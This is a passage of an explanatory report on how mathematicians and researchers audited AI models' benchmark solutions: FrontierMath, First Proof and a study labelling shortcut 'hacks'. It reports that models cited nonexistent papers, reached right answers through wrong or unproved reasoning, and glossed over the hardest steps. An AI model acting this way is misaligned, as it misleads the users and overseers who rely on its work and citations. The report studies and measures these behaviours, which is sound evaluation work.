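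Another mathematician, Asok (2025), gave a calmer account in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, written with input from five colleagues, including Panova. He reports that the models displayed "reasoning traces" as they worked, though neither he nor the magazine specifies whether these were complete or shortened. When a model's answer was correct, the trace sometimes indicated that the problem's construction allowed a solver to get the answer from a much simpler, related problem. This report calls these shortcut solutions. Asok compared them to an exam answer that is right for the wrong reason, which he would fail.

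He gives no count of them, and a count would not apply to the finished benchmark because the problems were still drafts. Participants spent most of the first day watching models attempt these drafts, which taught them what it took in practice to make a problem resistant to guessing. Epoch AI instructed them to be confident that anyone who found the answer had "legitimately reasoned through the underlying mathematics", so a shortcut in a trace was a reason to repair or drop the draft.

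Participants also learned about the models' limits from the displayed traces. Restating a problem about geometric shapes in the language of commutative rings, a translation algebraic geometers make easily, could change how a model responded. Models could not draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams. In combinatorics they applied standard methods well but failed on problems that required several steps and some ingenuity, even when participants supplied the relevant literature or the correct first steps.

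Asok doubted the impressions themselves. Stories of solved problems spread between the groups and created what he called a kind of echo effect, so the thirty mathematicians' astonished reactions were not independent. He also warned that fluent text easily looks about right to someone who doesn't read closely. Yang-Hui He, quoted in the magazine article alongside Ono, had the same worry and said o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation". The group eventually found ten problems that the model could not solve.

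### Deep Think on FrontierMath

Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, again leaving editorial control to Epoch AI. The model was a publicly available variation of the system that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Google offered no API for it, so four Epoch AI evaluators manually entered all 350 problems then in FrontierMath into the Gemini app. They saved the full text of each response and ran the answer code separately. If the app returned nothing, they tried again up to ten times, but nine problems never received a response.

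Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. The scores predate the June 2026 corrections to the benchmark and include nine answers that the evaluators accepted despite faulty formatting.

Google, unlike OpenAI, had access only to the twelve public sample problems, so Deep Think is unlikely to have learned the private answers from the benchmark's files. It could still recall a decisive result, or look one up, since the app let it search the web and run code. Epoch AI considers such searches legitimate, as it explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its comparison of Deep Think with GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy. Even a problem's author may not know what a search will find. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

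### The stack-sorting problem

The private problems can't be published as examples, but Deep Think also solved a variant of one of the public ones. The variant came from a mistake in the original submission that changed the problem. Epoch AI considers the variant somewhat more straightforward than the problems it aims for, even in the lower tiers. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved it, though no model did so every time.

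The problem concerns sorting with a stack, a pile from which one can take only the top item. Numbers arrive one at a time. If the stack is empty or the new number is smaller than the one on top, the new number goes on the stack. Otherwise the top number moves to the output, and the check repeats. Once the last number is on the stack, the remaining numbers move to the output from the top down.

If the input order is 4, 1, 6, 2, the 4 goes on the stack and the 1 goes on top of it. The 6 is larger than both, so 1 and then 4 move to the output before 6 goes on the stack. The 2 goes on top of the 6, and the stack then empties, which gives the output 1, 4, 2, 6. Mathematicians call this function from input orders to output orders the stack-sorting map. A descent is a place where the next number is smaller. The input has two descents, from 4 to 1 and from 6 to 2, and the output has one, from 4 to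 2.

To solve the problem, one has to recognise the map and the descents, and then either know a certain formula or derive it. Epoch AI cites the formula only as "Defant (2020)", which fits a theorem by Defant (2020), in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting*. If one puts *n* − 1 numbers in random order and passes them through the stack once, the average number of descents left is

(3 − (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + ... + 1/*n*!)) × *n* − 1.

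Here *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and 0! is 1. For three numbers, *n* is 4 and the formula gives 1/6. This matches a direct check of the six possible orders, where only 2, 3, 1 comes out unsorted, as 2, 1, 3. For large *n*, the sum in the inner brackets approaches *e*, about 2.718. A random order of 999 numbers has 499 descents on average before the pass and about 281 after it.

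### Finding the formula from small cases

In one published response, Deep Think used the correct formula but credited it to a 2000 paper by Bousquet-Mélou that does not contain it. When the evaluators asked about this, the model named the right paper but the wrong journal, and its links did not work.

The model appears to have recalled this solution, and Epoch AI accepts citing the theorem as one of the two ways to solve the problem. But the reference is false, so the formula's origin is unclear. The model might have remembered the theorem and forgotten its source, or found the formula by experiment and attached a plausible name to it. Its hidden reasoning might have shown which of these happened.

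At other times, Deep Think tried to derive the formula from scratch. Epoch AI found that these attempts succeeded only when the model calculated the quantity for small values of *n* and extrapolated.

A single pass always sorts one or two numbers, so no descents remain. The six orders of three numbers leave 1 descent in total. With four numbers, it helps to consider the position of the 4, because the numbers before the 4 leave the stack before those after it, and the 4 leaves last.

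- If the 4 is first or last, the other three numbers behave as they would alone. Each of these two positions contributes 1 descent.
- If the 4 is second, the single number before it comes out just ahead of the smaller of the two after it. That makes a descent unless the single number is 1. There are two such choices and two orders for the remaining pair, so this position contributes 4.
- If the 4 is third, the larger of the two numbers before it comes out just ahead of the single number after it. That makes a descent unless the single number is 3, which again contributes 4.

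The total is 10. The same method, with more cases, gives 83 for five numbers. The pattern in the totals 0, 0, 1, 10, 83 is easier to see if one adds 1 for every order.

| Numbers to sort | Possible orders | Total descents after one pass | Descents plus orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| 5 | 120 | 83 | 203 |

Each new entry in the last column is the previous entry multiplied by 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn, minus 1: 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, 5 × 7 − 1 = 34 and 6 × 34 − 1 = 203. For six numbers, the rule gives 7 × 203 − 1 = 1,420. Subtracting the 720 orders leaves 700 descents, which is correct.

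A little algebra turns the rule into Defant's formula. Dividing the first entry by 2!, the second by 3! and so on gives 1/2, 1/3, 7/24, 17/60 and 203/720. These values fall by 1/3!, 1/4!, 1/5! and 1/6! in turn. If this pattern continues, the value after dividing by *n*! is 1/2 − 1/3! − 1/4! − ... − 1/*n*!, which equals 3 minus the sum in the formula. Multiplying this by *n* gives the average number of descents plus 1.

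The phrase "if that continues" is an unproved assumption in this reasoning. The numbers 1, 2, 7 and 34 also count the ways to place any number of rooks, including none, on square chessboards of side 0, 1, 2 and 3 so that no rook attacks another. A solver who stopped at four numbers and recognised the rook sequence would have predicted 209, the count for a board of side 4, but the correct next entry is 203. A model with Python can easily compute several more cases and rule out the rook sequence. After eight or nine matches, its rule would very probably be correct, but the model would still have no reason why the rule holds for 999 numbers.

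Defant's proof supplies that reason. He packs the counts for every length into a single power series, an infinite sum of powers of a variable *z* in which each coefficient stores one count. He then finds an exact expression for the series, using a correspondence between two kinds of quantity from probability theory, free and classical cumulants. From this expression he obtains another series, in which the coefficient of *zⁿ* is the average number of descents plus 1, divided by *n*:

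(1 + 2*z* − *eᶻ*) / (1 − *z*).

Dividing a series by 1 − *z* replaces each coefficient with the sum of all coefficients up to and including it. The coefficients of the numerator up to *zⁿ* add up to 1 + 2 minus the sum of 1/*j*! for *j* from 0 to *n*, which is the expression in the formula. The argument covers every length at once, and the same method gives the variance.

Defant called the formula "shockingly simple" and saw no apparent way to prove by standard methods even that the average, divided by *n*, approaches a limit. The problem is a poor test of understanding because the formula is easy to spot in a table but hard to prove. In the same paper, Defant calculated how the first few moments (measures of a distribution's shape) behave for long orders and saw that they matched those of a normal distribution. He extrapolated that the number of descents is normally distributed in the limit,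 and stated this as a conjecture. Deep Think's task required an answer and did not allow for a conjecture.

The extrapolated solutions are heuristic by the definitions used here. Epoch AI praised their calculations but noted that the solutions avoid a deeper understanding of the subject. From the start, Besiroglu and colleagues intended FrontierMath problems to resist extrapolation, and one easier-than-usual public problem can't show how often it works on the private ones. Epoch AI doesn't say how many times it posed the problem or how often the model took each route. The example shows that a solution can be audited even when the reasoning behind it is hidden, since a response that openly extends a table of small cases is easy to classify. The response with the wrong citation is harder to classify, although it looks more like finished mathematics.

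### What the mathematicians concluded

Deep Think solved five Tier 4 problems, including one that no other developer's model had solved. Jonathan Novak, who wrote that problem, explained that it belongs to a fairly large class of limits in random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, and that essentially the same argument works for all of them. He wrote that Deep Think's approach was "identical to what I had in mind."

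Novak's comment is the clearest verdict in the report that a model reached a correct answer by the intended approach. But he did not say whether the solution justified every step, and his description of the problem suggests that the main difficulty was knowing the standard argument. Epoch AI published no comparable comments on the other four solutions, so his favourable verdict does not show how many of the five were sound.

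Dan Romik, one of two mathematicians whom Epoch AI commissioned to use Deep Think, wrote two challenge problems in the style of Tier 4. The model solved the first by recognising its connection to known techniques and applying them heuristically. It failed to solve the second, which Romik thought required more creative leaps. To his amazement, the older o3-mini had once solved that problem. A single success or failure on one problem is weak evidence of which model is stronger. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, in different set-ups, the model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

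Romik saw some value in heuristic work. He credited Deep Think with an "intuitive understanding of subtle concepts" and with a highly nontrivial intuitive leap on one problem, but found that it lacked the originality and deep reasoning of a good human mathematician. When he asked it to prove a lemma in number theory, it gave a correct proof with accurate references.

The second mathematician, Paata Ivanisvili, had more trouble with the references. He tried eight problems from his own research, and on six of them Deep Think cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. Once it attributed a counterexample to two of his collaborators, which made the error easy to spot. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. This makes recalled steps harder for an auditor to assess than they look, because a step may be true even if the cited paper does not support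 it.

### Background, precision and creativity

Novak's and Romik's comments cover only a handful of problems. Epoch AI took a broader view by comparing Deep Think's results on the Tier 1 to 3 problems with ratings from the people who wrote them. The writers had rated, from 1 to 5, how much background knowledge, precise execution and creative problem solving each problem required. Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings. The correlation with success was −0.22 for background, −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The creativity result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

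All three correlations are weak. Squaring them suggests that background accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in success, precision for 6% and creativity for less than 1%. The difference between the correlations for background and creativity is also uncertain. If the calculation covered the 290 private problems in these tiers, their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.33 to −0.11 for background and from −0.20 to 0.03 for creativity. Epoch AI noted that such ratings are difficult to standardise.

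The weak creativity correlation does not show that Deep Think was creative. The authors rated the solution they had in mind, and the model may have used another. A solver with enough knowledge can also do without creativity if the literature already contains the idea a problem needs, and Epoch AI called background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible". A solver with enough computing power may be able to find the idea from a table of small cases. A creative solver and a well-read one could therefore produce the same correlation, and telling them apart requires reading the solutions.

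Epoch AI concluded that better knowledge and more precise calculation best explained Deep Think's progress. This fits what Novak and Romik described, but the correlations add little support. They compare one model's results on different problems, whereas explaining progress requires comparing models, and Epoch AI found the same general pattern in most of the models it had tested.

### The snail problem

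The contrast between answer and argument was starker on a contest problem from the 2024 IMO. In it, a snail named Turbo tries to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo returns to the start whenever he meets a monster, but remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is 3.

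Deep Think gave that answer in 4 of 10 runs, each time with completely incorrect reasoning. It had Turbo go down two adjacent columns to find their monsters, then claimed, without describing the route, that a third attempt must succeed. If the two monsters are diagonal neighbours, Turbo cannot slip between them, and the plan fails. Grading only the final answers would have given the model 40% on this problem, instead of the zero its proofs would have earned.

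The model may have recalled the answer, 3, since the problem and its solution were public before the model's training data ended. Epoch AI had seen Grok 4 reach the same answer several times in ten runs, with the same plan of exploring two adjacent columns and zigzagging between the monsters. That plan doesn't lead to 3, so both models probably got the number from somewhere else, but neither test could show where.

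## 2026: problem authors review solutions to FrontierMath's hardest tier

### Authors as reviewers

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems in all test runs combined. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not adequately justified.

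Most Tier 4 problems come from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and condensed the result into a question that a program can grade. When a model solves one of these problems for the first time, Epoch AI may ask its author to comment, as it did after Deep Think solved Novak's problem.

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved a problem that no other model had solved, and it did so in both of its runs. Epoch AI published the result with a comment from the problem's author. Two correct answers make a blind guess very unlikely, but the model could still have used a shortcut, since a shortcut that works once will usually work again.

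### The January 2026 reviews

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* collected several problem authors' reactions to GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI had tested the model by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out. The model solved 15 of the 48 private problems (31%), compared with a previous record of 19%. Four of the 15 had not been solved by any model in any earlier run.

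One of the four was by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry. He suggested trying a harder formulation of the same problem, and the model solved that too. This kind of follow-up tests for lucky guesses and memorised answers in a way that reading the solution alone cannot, because neither would carry over to a new version. A heuristic method still might.

GPT-5.2 was the first model to solve Ken Ono's problem, using its highest reasoning setting (xhigh), and GPT-5.2 Pro also solved it. Ono reviewed the solution favourably overall but found the prose explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. His criticism applies to the written solution, not necessarily to the model's reasoning.

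Dan Romik was impressed by the solution to his problem, though Epoch AI does not report why. He had been a critical reader a few months earlier, when he found that Deep Think lacked the originality of a good human mathematician.

Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two problems. GPT-5 was the first to solve one of them, and GPT-5.1 was the first to solve the other. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. Epoch AI calls the solutions valid, but Pantone noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

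Epoch AI does not describe these shortcuts, but a textbook example shows what one can look like in this field. The example counts routes across an *n*-by-*n* grid, from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, that move right, up or diagonally and never rise above the main diagonal. For *n* = 1 to 6, there are 2, 6, 22, 90, 394 and 1,806 routes. A problem might require the exact limit of the ratio of successive counts.

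The intended solution would break long routes into shorter ones. A route is either empty, or a diagonal step followed by another route, or a step right and a matching step up with one route between them and another after them. If *S* is the power series whose coefficients are the counts, then *S* = 1 + *xS* + *xS*². The solution for *S* contains the square root of 1 − 6*x* + *x*². The ratio approaches 3 + 2√2, the reciprocal of that polynomial's smaller root.

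A solver with a computer can skip all of this. It can count the routes on large grids, estimate the limit as 5.828427 and search for a simple equation with that solution. The search finds *x*² − 6*x* + 1 = 0, which again gives 3 + 2√2. The estimate agrees with this number to six decimal places, but the search doesn't prove that the limit equals it.

A solver can sometimes make such a shortcut rigorous. If it proves that the limit solves a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients between −6 and 6, only finitely many candidates remain, and a precise enough estimate with a proven error bound eliminates all but one. The solutions to Pantone's two problems could have been either rigorous or heuristic, and either kind would count as a shortcut if it skipped the step he wanted to test.

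In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Pantone wrote the problem, and in henry's report he says that earlier AI systems would find numerical shortcuts but that this solution was quite close to his own. He judged both the old and new solutions, so a more lenient reader cannot explain the contrast. The choice of problem might explain it. This one may have gone unsolved for so long because no numerical shortcut worked on it.

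The January post also describes a problem that models kept getting wrong. Its author thinks they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to try to prove the assumption, and he found that the truth was more subtle. In the o3-mini-high trace, the model also applied an unproved conjecture, but that conjecture was true and the answer earned full credit. An answer checker penalises an unproved assumption only when it is false, so an auditor who reads only correct answers will never see the false ones.

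### A forgotten preprint and a summation trick

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the Tier 4 record to 38%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved one problem no model had solved before, but that in a preliminary analysis it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

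If the analysis is right, the model recalled the decisive result, though it broke no rule by searching for it. A problem can be hard to guess and kept secret and still be solved this way. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, suggests that search had mattered before. In its comparison, 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5, which had no search tool, added only one. According to Epoch AI, FrontierMath contains no problems that a solver can just look up, so even a well-chosen paper normally leaves some work to do.

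Epoch AI also gave GPT-5.4, at the xhigh setting, ten additional attempts at each Tier 4 problem. In one attempt, it solved a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, an enthusiastic article on an advocacy site, reproduces his comments. He called the solution "very nice, clean" and almost human, singled out "one very nice summation trick", and said the solution was not "a bad hack". He also said he had curated the task for about 20 years.

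According to the site's paraphrase, the trick let the model "extrapolate" a solution path and avoid the most advanced machinery. "Extrapolate" could mean that the model extended a pattern without proof, which would make its solution heuristic. But the word does not appear in Naskręcki's quoted remarks, and his description of "good mathematics written in a nice way" suggests a sounder argument.

Naskręcki also examined the failures. Each of the eleven runs tried a slightly different tactic, and only one reached the conclusion on which the whole solution depended. He took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was still fragile. His summary of the runs was semi-automatic, and he called it a "very basic overview", so it is weaker evidence than his verdict on the successful solution.

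### Why the verdicts do not give a frequency

The table lists the reviews from 2026, including the explanation for the unsolved problem.

| Problem's author | Model | Reported verdict | How the model reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hass | GPT-5.2 Pro | Suggested a harder version, which the model also solved | Not stated |
| Ono | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) and GPT-5.2 Pro | Generally favourable, but the explanation somewhat lacked rigor | Not stated |
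| Romik | GPT-5.2 Pro | Impressed | Not stated |
| Pantone (two problems) | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro | Valid, with unintended numerical shortcuts | Shortcut, possibly heuristic |
| Unnamed | Several, all unsuccessful | Models probably leave a plausible assumption unproved | Heuristic, with a wrong answer |
| Unnamed | GPT-5.4 Pro | A 2011 preprint appeared to replace much of the intended work (preliminary analysis) | Probably recalled |
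| Naskręcki | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Clean and very impressive | An unexpected trick, details private |
| Pantone (last unsolved problem) | GPT-6 Astra | Close to his own solution | Apparently the intended route |

The share of rows in this table with shortcuts may not match the share among all solved problems. Problem authors commented on five of the 15 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved, and two of those five solutions used unintended shortcuts. Nobody has published a review of the other ten. Even if the other three reviewed solutions used no shortcuts, the share among all 15 could be anywhere from 2 in 15 (13%) to 12 in 15 (80%).

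Epoch AI did not draw the five at random, either. It tends to publish comments on first solutions, which are to the problems that models had gone longest without solving. Such problems may be harder than the rest to solve by a shortcut, or a model may have solved them only because it finally found a shortcut. The selection could therefore bias the share in either direction.

The mathematicians also commented on different things. Pantone described a method, Ono assessed an explanation, and Romik expressed admiration, which could apply to either a rigorous proof or an ingenious heuristic. A second mathematician could resolve some of this uncertainty by reading the solutions, but they are private. Naskręcki said he could not share details of any of the eleven attempts because his problem was still being used to test new models.

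### Held-out problems and memorised solutions

A model can also recall an answer from the benchmark itself. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used until June 2026, along with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the other 20. OpenAI's models did worse on the shared problems than on the held-out ones, though they should have done better if they had memorised the shared solutions.

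| Model | Solved among 28 shared problems | Solved among 20 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the model's 15 successes had fallen at random among the 48 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figure is about 7%, and Epoch AI did not consider the difference in its results significant. The three rows are not independent evidence because they cover the same problems and related models.

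The most natural explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be somewhat easier. This possibility also limits the test, because if they are much easier, a model could have memorised two or three shared solutions and still produced these results. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro instead did better on the shared problems, solving 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions it lacks, but this difference is not significant either.

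The comparison makes it implausible that memorised benchmark solutions account for most of the Tier 4 scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved half of the held-out problems, even though OpenAI had neither their statements nor their solutions.

### Wrong reference answers

All these counts rely on Epoch AI's reference answers and problem statements, many of which contained errors. According to henry, OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began an independent check. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for suspicious points, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

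The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, which left 43 problems in that tier. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Some corrections may have changed only a problem's wording, so the share of stored answers that were wrong may be lower.

A wrong reference answer distorts an audit of correct answers in two ways. A model that solves the problem soundly gets no credit, so an auditor of "correct" solutions never reads its work. Any solution that does get credit must be unsound, because it reached the same wrong answer, perhaps by making the same false assumption as the problem's author or by recalling the stored answer.

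Epoch AI had already found errors in the benchmark in January, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A faulty grader had rejected correct answers that five model settings, including GPT-5 Pro, gave to one Tier 4 problem. The statement of another problem contained an error. After Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort answered it correctly.

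The changelog also mentions a misstated public problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one its author had intended. These are the first twelve decimal digits of 3 − *e*, the constant in Defant's formula, so this appears to be the stack-sorting problem that Deep Think sometimes solved by extrapolation.

Scores rose across the board after the June revision, but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to the Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This suggests that the errors had lowered scores more than they had raised them. However, part of any rise on Tier 4 could come from dividing by a smaller number of problems. GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers are 31% of 48 problems, but they would be 37% of 41 if Epoch AI had removed seven problems the model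 had failed.

The errors also affect the 2025 survey by Ho and colleagues. At the average error rate, about 12 of the 29 problems they sampled would later have needed correction or removal. Some of the 16 answers they counted as wrong may have been right, and some of the 13 they counted as correct may have matched a faulty reference answer.

### Near-perfect scores in September 2026

On the corrected problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and normally excluded from scoring, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41. When the tier launched fourteen months earlier, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated once every problem had been solved at least once by some model.

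By then AI models had produced far more correct answers than ever, but experts had not kept pace in reviewing them. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its mathematics publications still included no review of Astra's Tier 4 solutions. Pantone's remark appears to be the only published comment on them by a problem's author. It is favourable and well informed, but it covers only one solution. The other 39 or so could be rigorous, heuristic or recalled.

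Epoch AI has also introduced a benchmark that requires the argument as well as the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, which checks every step. Astra solved two (3%). The drop from its 98% on Tier 4 does not measure how much of that score came from shortcuts, because the Erdős problems are unsolved and probably much harder. But Lean does not accept a pattern without a proof, so experts do not need to check the logic of the two solutions, provided that the formal statements match the original problems.

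### What it takes to grade whole proofs

The second round of First Proof tested how far expert readers could replace the answer checker. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. While selecting problems, they dropped one at its author's request because a language model had found a reference from which the result quickly followed. The 2011 preprint would have been harmless if a similar search had found it before the test.

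Four AI systems produced 39 proofs, one fewer than planned because a technical fault left one system an entry short. Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, refereed them, and at least two referees read each proof. The proofs carried random animal names, such as Ocelot, so the referees did not know which system had written which. Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee trusted a specialist to fix it without a further check.

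In the final decisions, five proofs were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions and 19 deserved rejection. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Problem 8 asks whether a certain order-reversing symmetry of a combinatorial structure extends to a larger one. Three systems reached the correct answer, yes, and an answer checker would have accepted it, but none of their proofs passed. One skipped the crucial step with a vague appeal to standard arguments, and another relied on a supposed fact that is not in the literature. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems repeatedly worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. On Problem 5, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the correct conclusion by citing a theorem as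 if it held everywhere instead of almost everywhere, an error that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing.

Refereeing is less effective at detecting recalled arguments. Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, to a new setting. One followed parts of the paper line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The rules did not let referees grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions for poor citation, so all three passed. A passing grade is therefore evidence that an argument is sound, but not that the model came up with it.

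The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. If all 30 worked both days, they spent a combined 60 days on 39 proofs, or about a day and a half per proof. That estimate excludes the organisers' editorial decisions, which took until 8 June, and the earlier refereeing of the human solutions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* notes that journals often take half a year or more to review a typical proof. First Proof paid its referees, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

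At the same rate, refereeing one solution to each of the 43 Tier 4 problems would take about 66 working days, and refereeing one to each of FrontierMath's 338 problems would take about 520. A reader who only wanted to know how a model found its answer might need less time, especially if they wrote the problem. Generating solutions costs far less than refereeing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated all ten of its First Proof solutions for $117.

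## August 2026: experts label shortcuts in solutions to Humanity's Last Exam

First Proof's referees needed roughly a day and a half for each proof. Ren and colleagues' August 2026 study needed much less expert time per solution. Specialists labelled 300 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and the researchers used the labels to tune a panel of language models that could label thousands more. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam and Olympiad-level collections, and eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to them. That is enough to estimate each model's rate of shortcuts, but the estimates depend on what the experts counted as a shortcut and how closely the panel's labels match theirs.

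### Three tests for a hack

Ren and colleagues use three questions to decide whether a correct solution is a hack, that is, whether a shortcut has replaced the ability under test:

- Targeted crux: does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing an incidental intermediate value is not enough.
- Capability bypass: does the strategy avoid the ability under test, or does it exercise that ability in an unexpected way?
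- Derivational support: does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Two chemistry solutions illustrate the last question. In one, the model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this compound is 81% metal by mass, as the problem required, and stopped. It never worked out the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In the other solution, the model had to identify a different metal salt and first derived an equation from the given masses. It then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

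The definition makes sense only for problems that test a derivation. An early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of the solutions to a set of knowledge questions, where recalling the answer is the intended method. Ren and colleagues therefore advise against auditing knowledge-based subjects this way. Humanity's Last Exam mixes both kinds of question, so they recommend treating its subjects separately.

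### Six types of shortcut

The study sorts hacks into five named types and a group for the rest. For each category, the table shows whether the closest term is rigorous, heuristic, guessed or recalled. It also gives the category's share of the 405 mathematics solutions that the judge flagged.

| Type | What the solver does | Nearest term | Share in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | Supplies a formula from memory or plausibility, then fits or checks its constants | Recalled or heuristic | 44.0% |
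| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it is consistent with the question | Guessed or recalled | 24.7% |
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated calculation where the problem expects a derivation | Usually heuristic | 9.1% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | Heuristic | 8.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | Heuristic, or rigorous if complete | 7.2% |
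| Other | Asserts a decisive result or solves a simpler problem instead | None | 6.7% |

In one case of pattern guessing, the model was working with a sequence defined in terms of itself. It listed the first terms, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and guessed that each term is its position multiplied by a constant and rounded down. From the tenth term, 16, it estimated the constant as 1.6, then settled on the golden ratio, about 1.618, because that fitted too. Ten terms are not enough to tell which constant is right, because both give the same sequence up to the twelfth term. The thirteenth term is 20 for a constant of 1.6 and 21 for the golden ratio.

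Recalled and heuristic steps are harder to tell apart in a case of formula guessing. A problem asked for the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that for 2*m* points the maximum "is known to be" 2*m*² − 2*m* + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted *m* = 519. A reader of the solution can't tell whether the model remembered the formula or found it by fitting a quadratic to those three cases. The matches are some evidence that the formula is correct if the model remembered it, but not if the model fitted it, because some quadratic passes through any three such values.

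Asking a model for an answer without reasoning can help to detect recall. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model's correct answers to contest problems. Some solutions contained "miracle steps", in which the model jumped abruptly to the right expression with no valid derivation. The researchers then made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 leading candidates. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other unsound solutions. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor to miracle steps. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the second figure is also high, but it bears on whether a model recalled its answer, which the labels in the Alibaba study leave open.

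The type labels are also much less reliable than the decision to flag a solution. Experts and an early version of the judge both called 67 solutions hacks, but they agreed on the type for only 47.8% of them. The experts put 27 of the 67 in the residual group, so the five named types describe the shortcuts less completely than the table suggests.

### Six consecutive primes

The study's main example is a case of numerical search. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack on all three tests. They object in particular that the search checks only that the candidate primes multiply to the given number.

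For this problem, however, finding primes with the right product proves the answer. A smaller version is to find three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, so the solver tries primes near 10. The product 5 × 7 × 11 is only 385, but 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order, so no other primes can give 1,001. The same theorem rules out any alternative to the six large primes.

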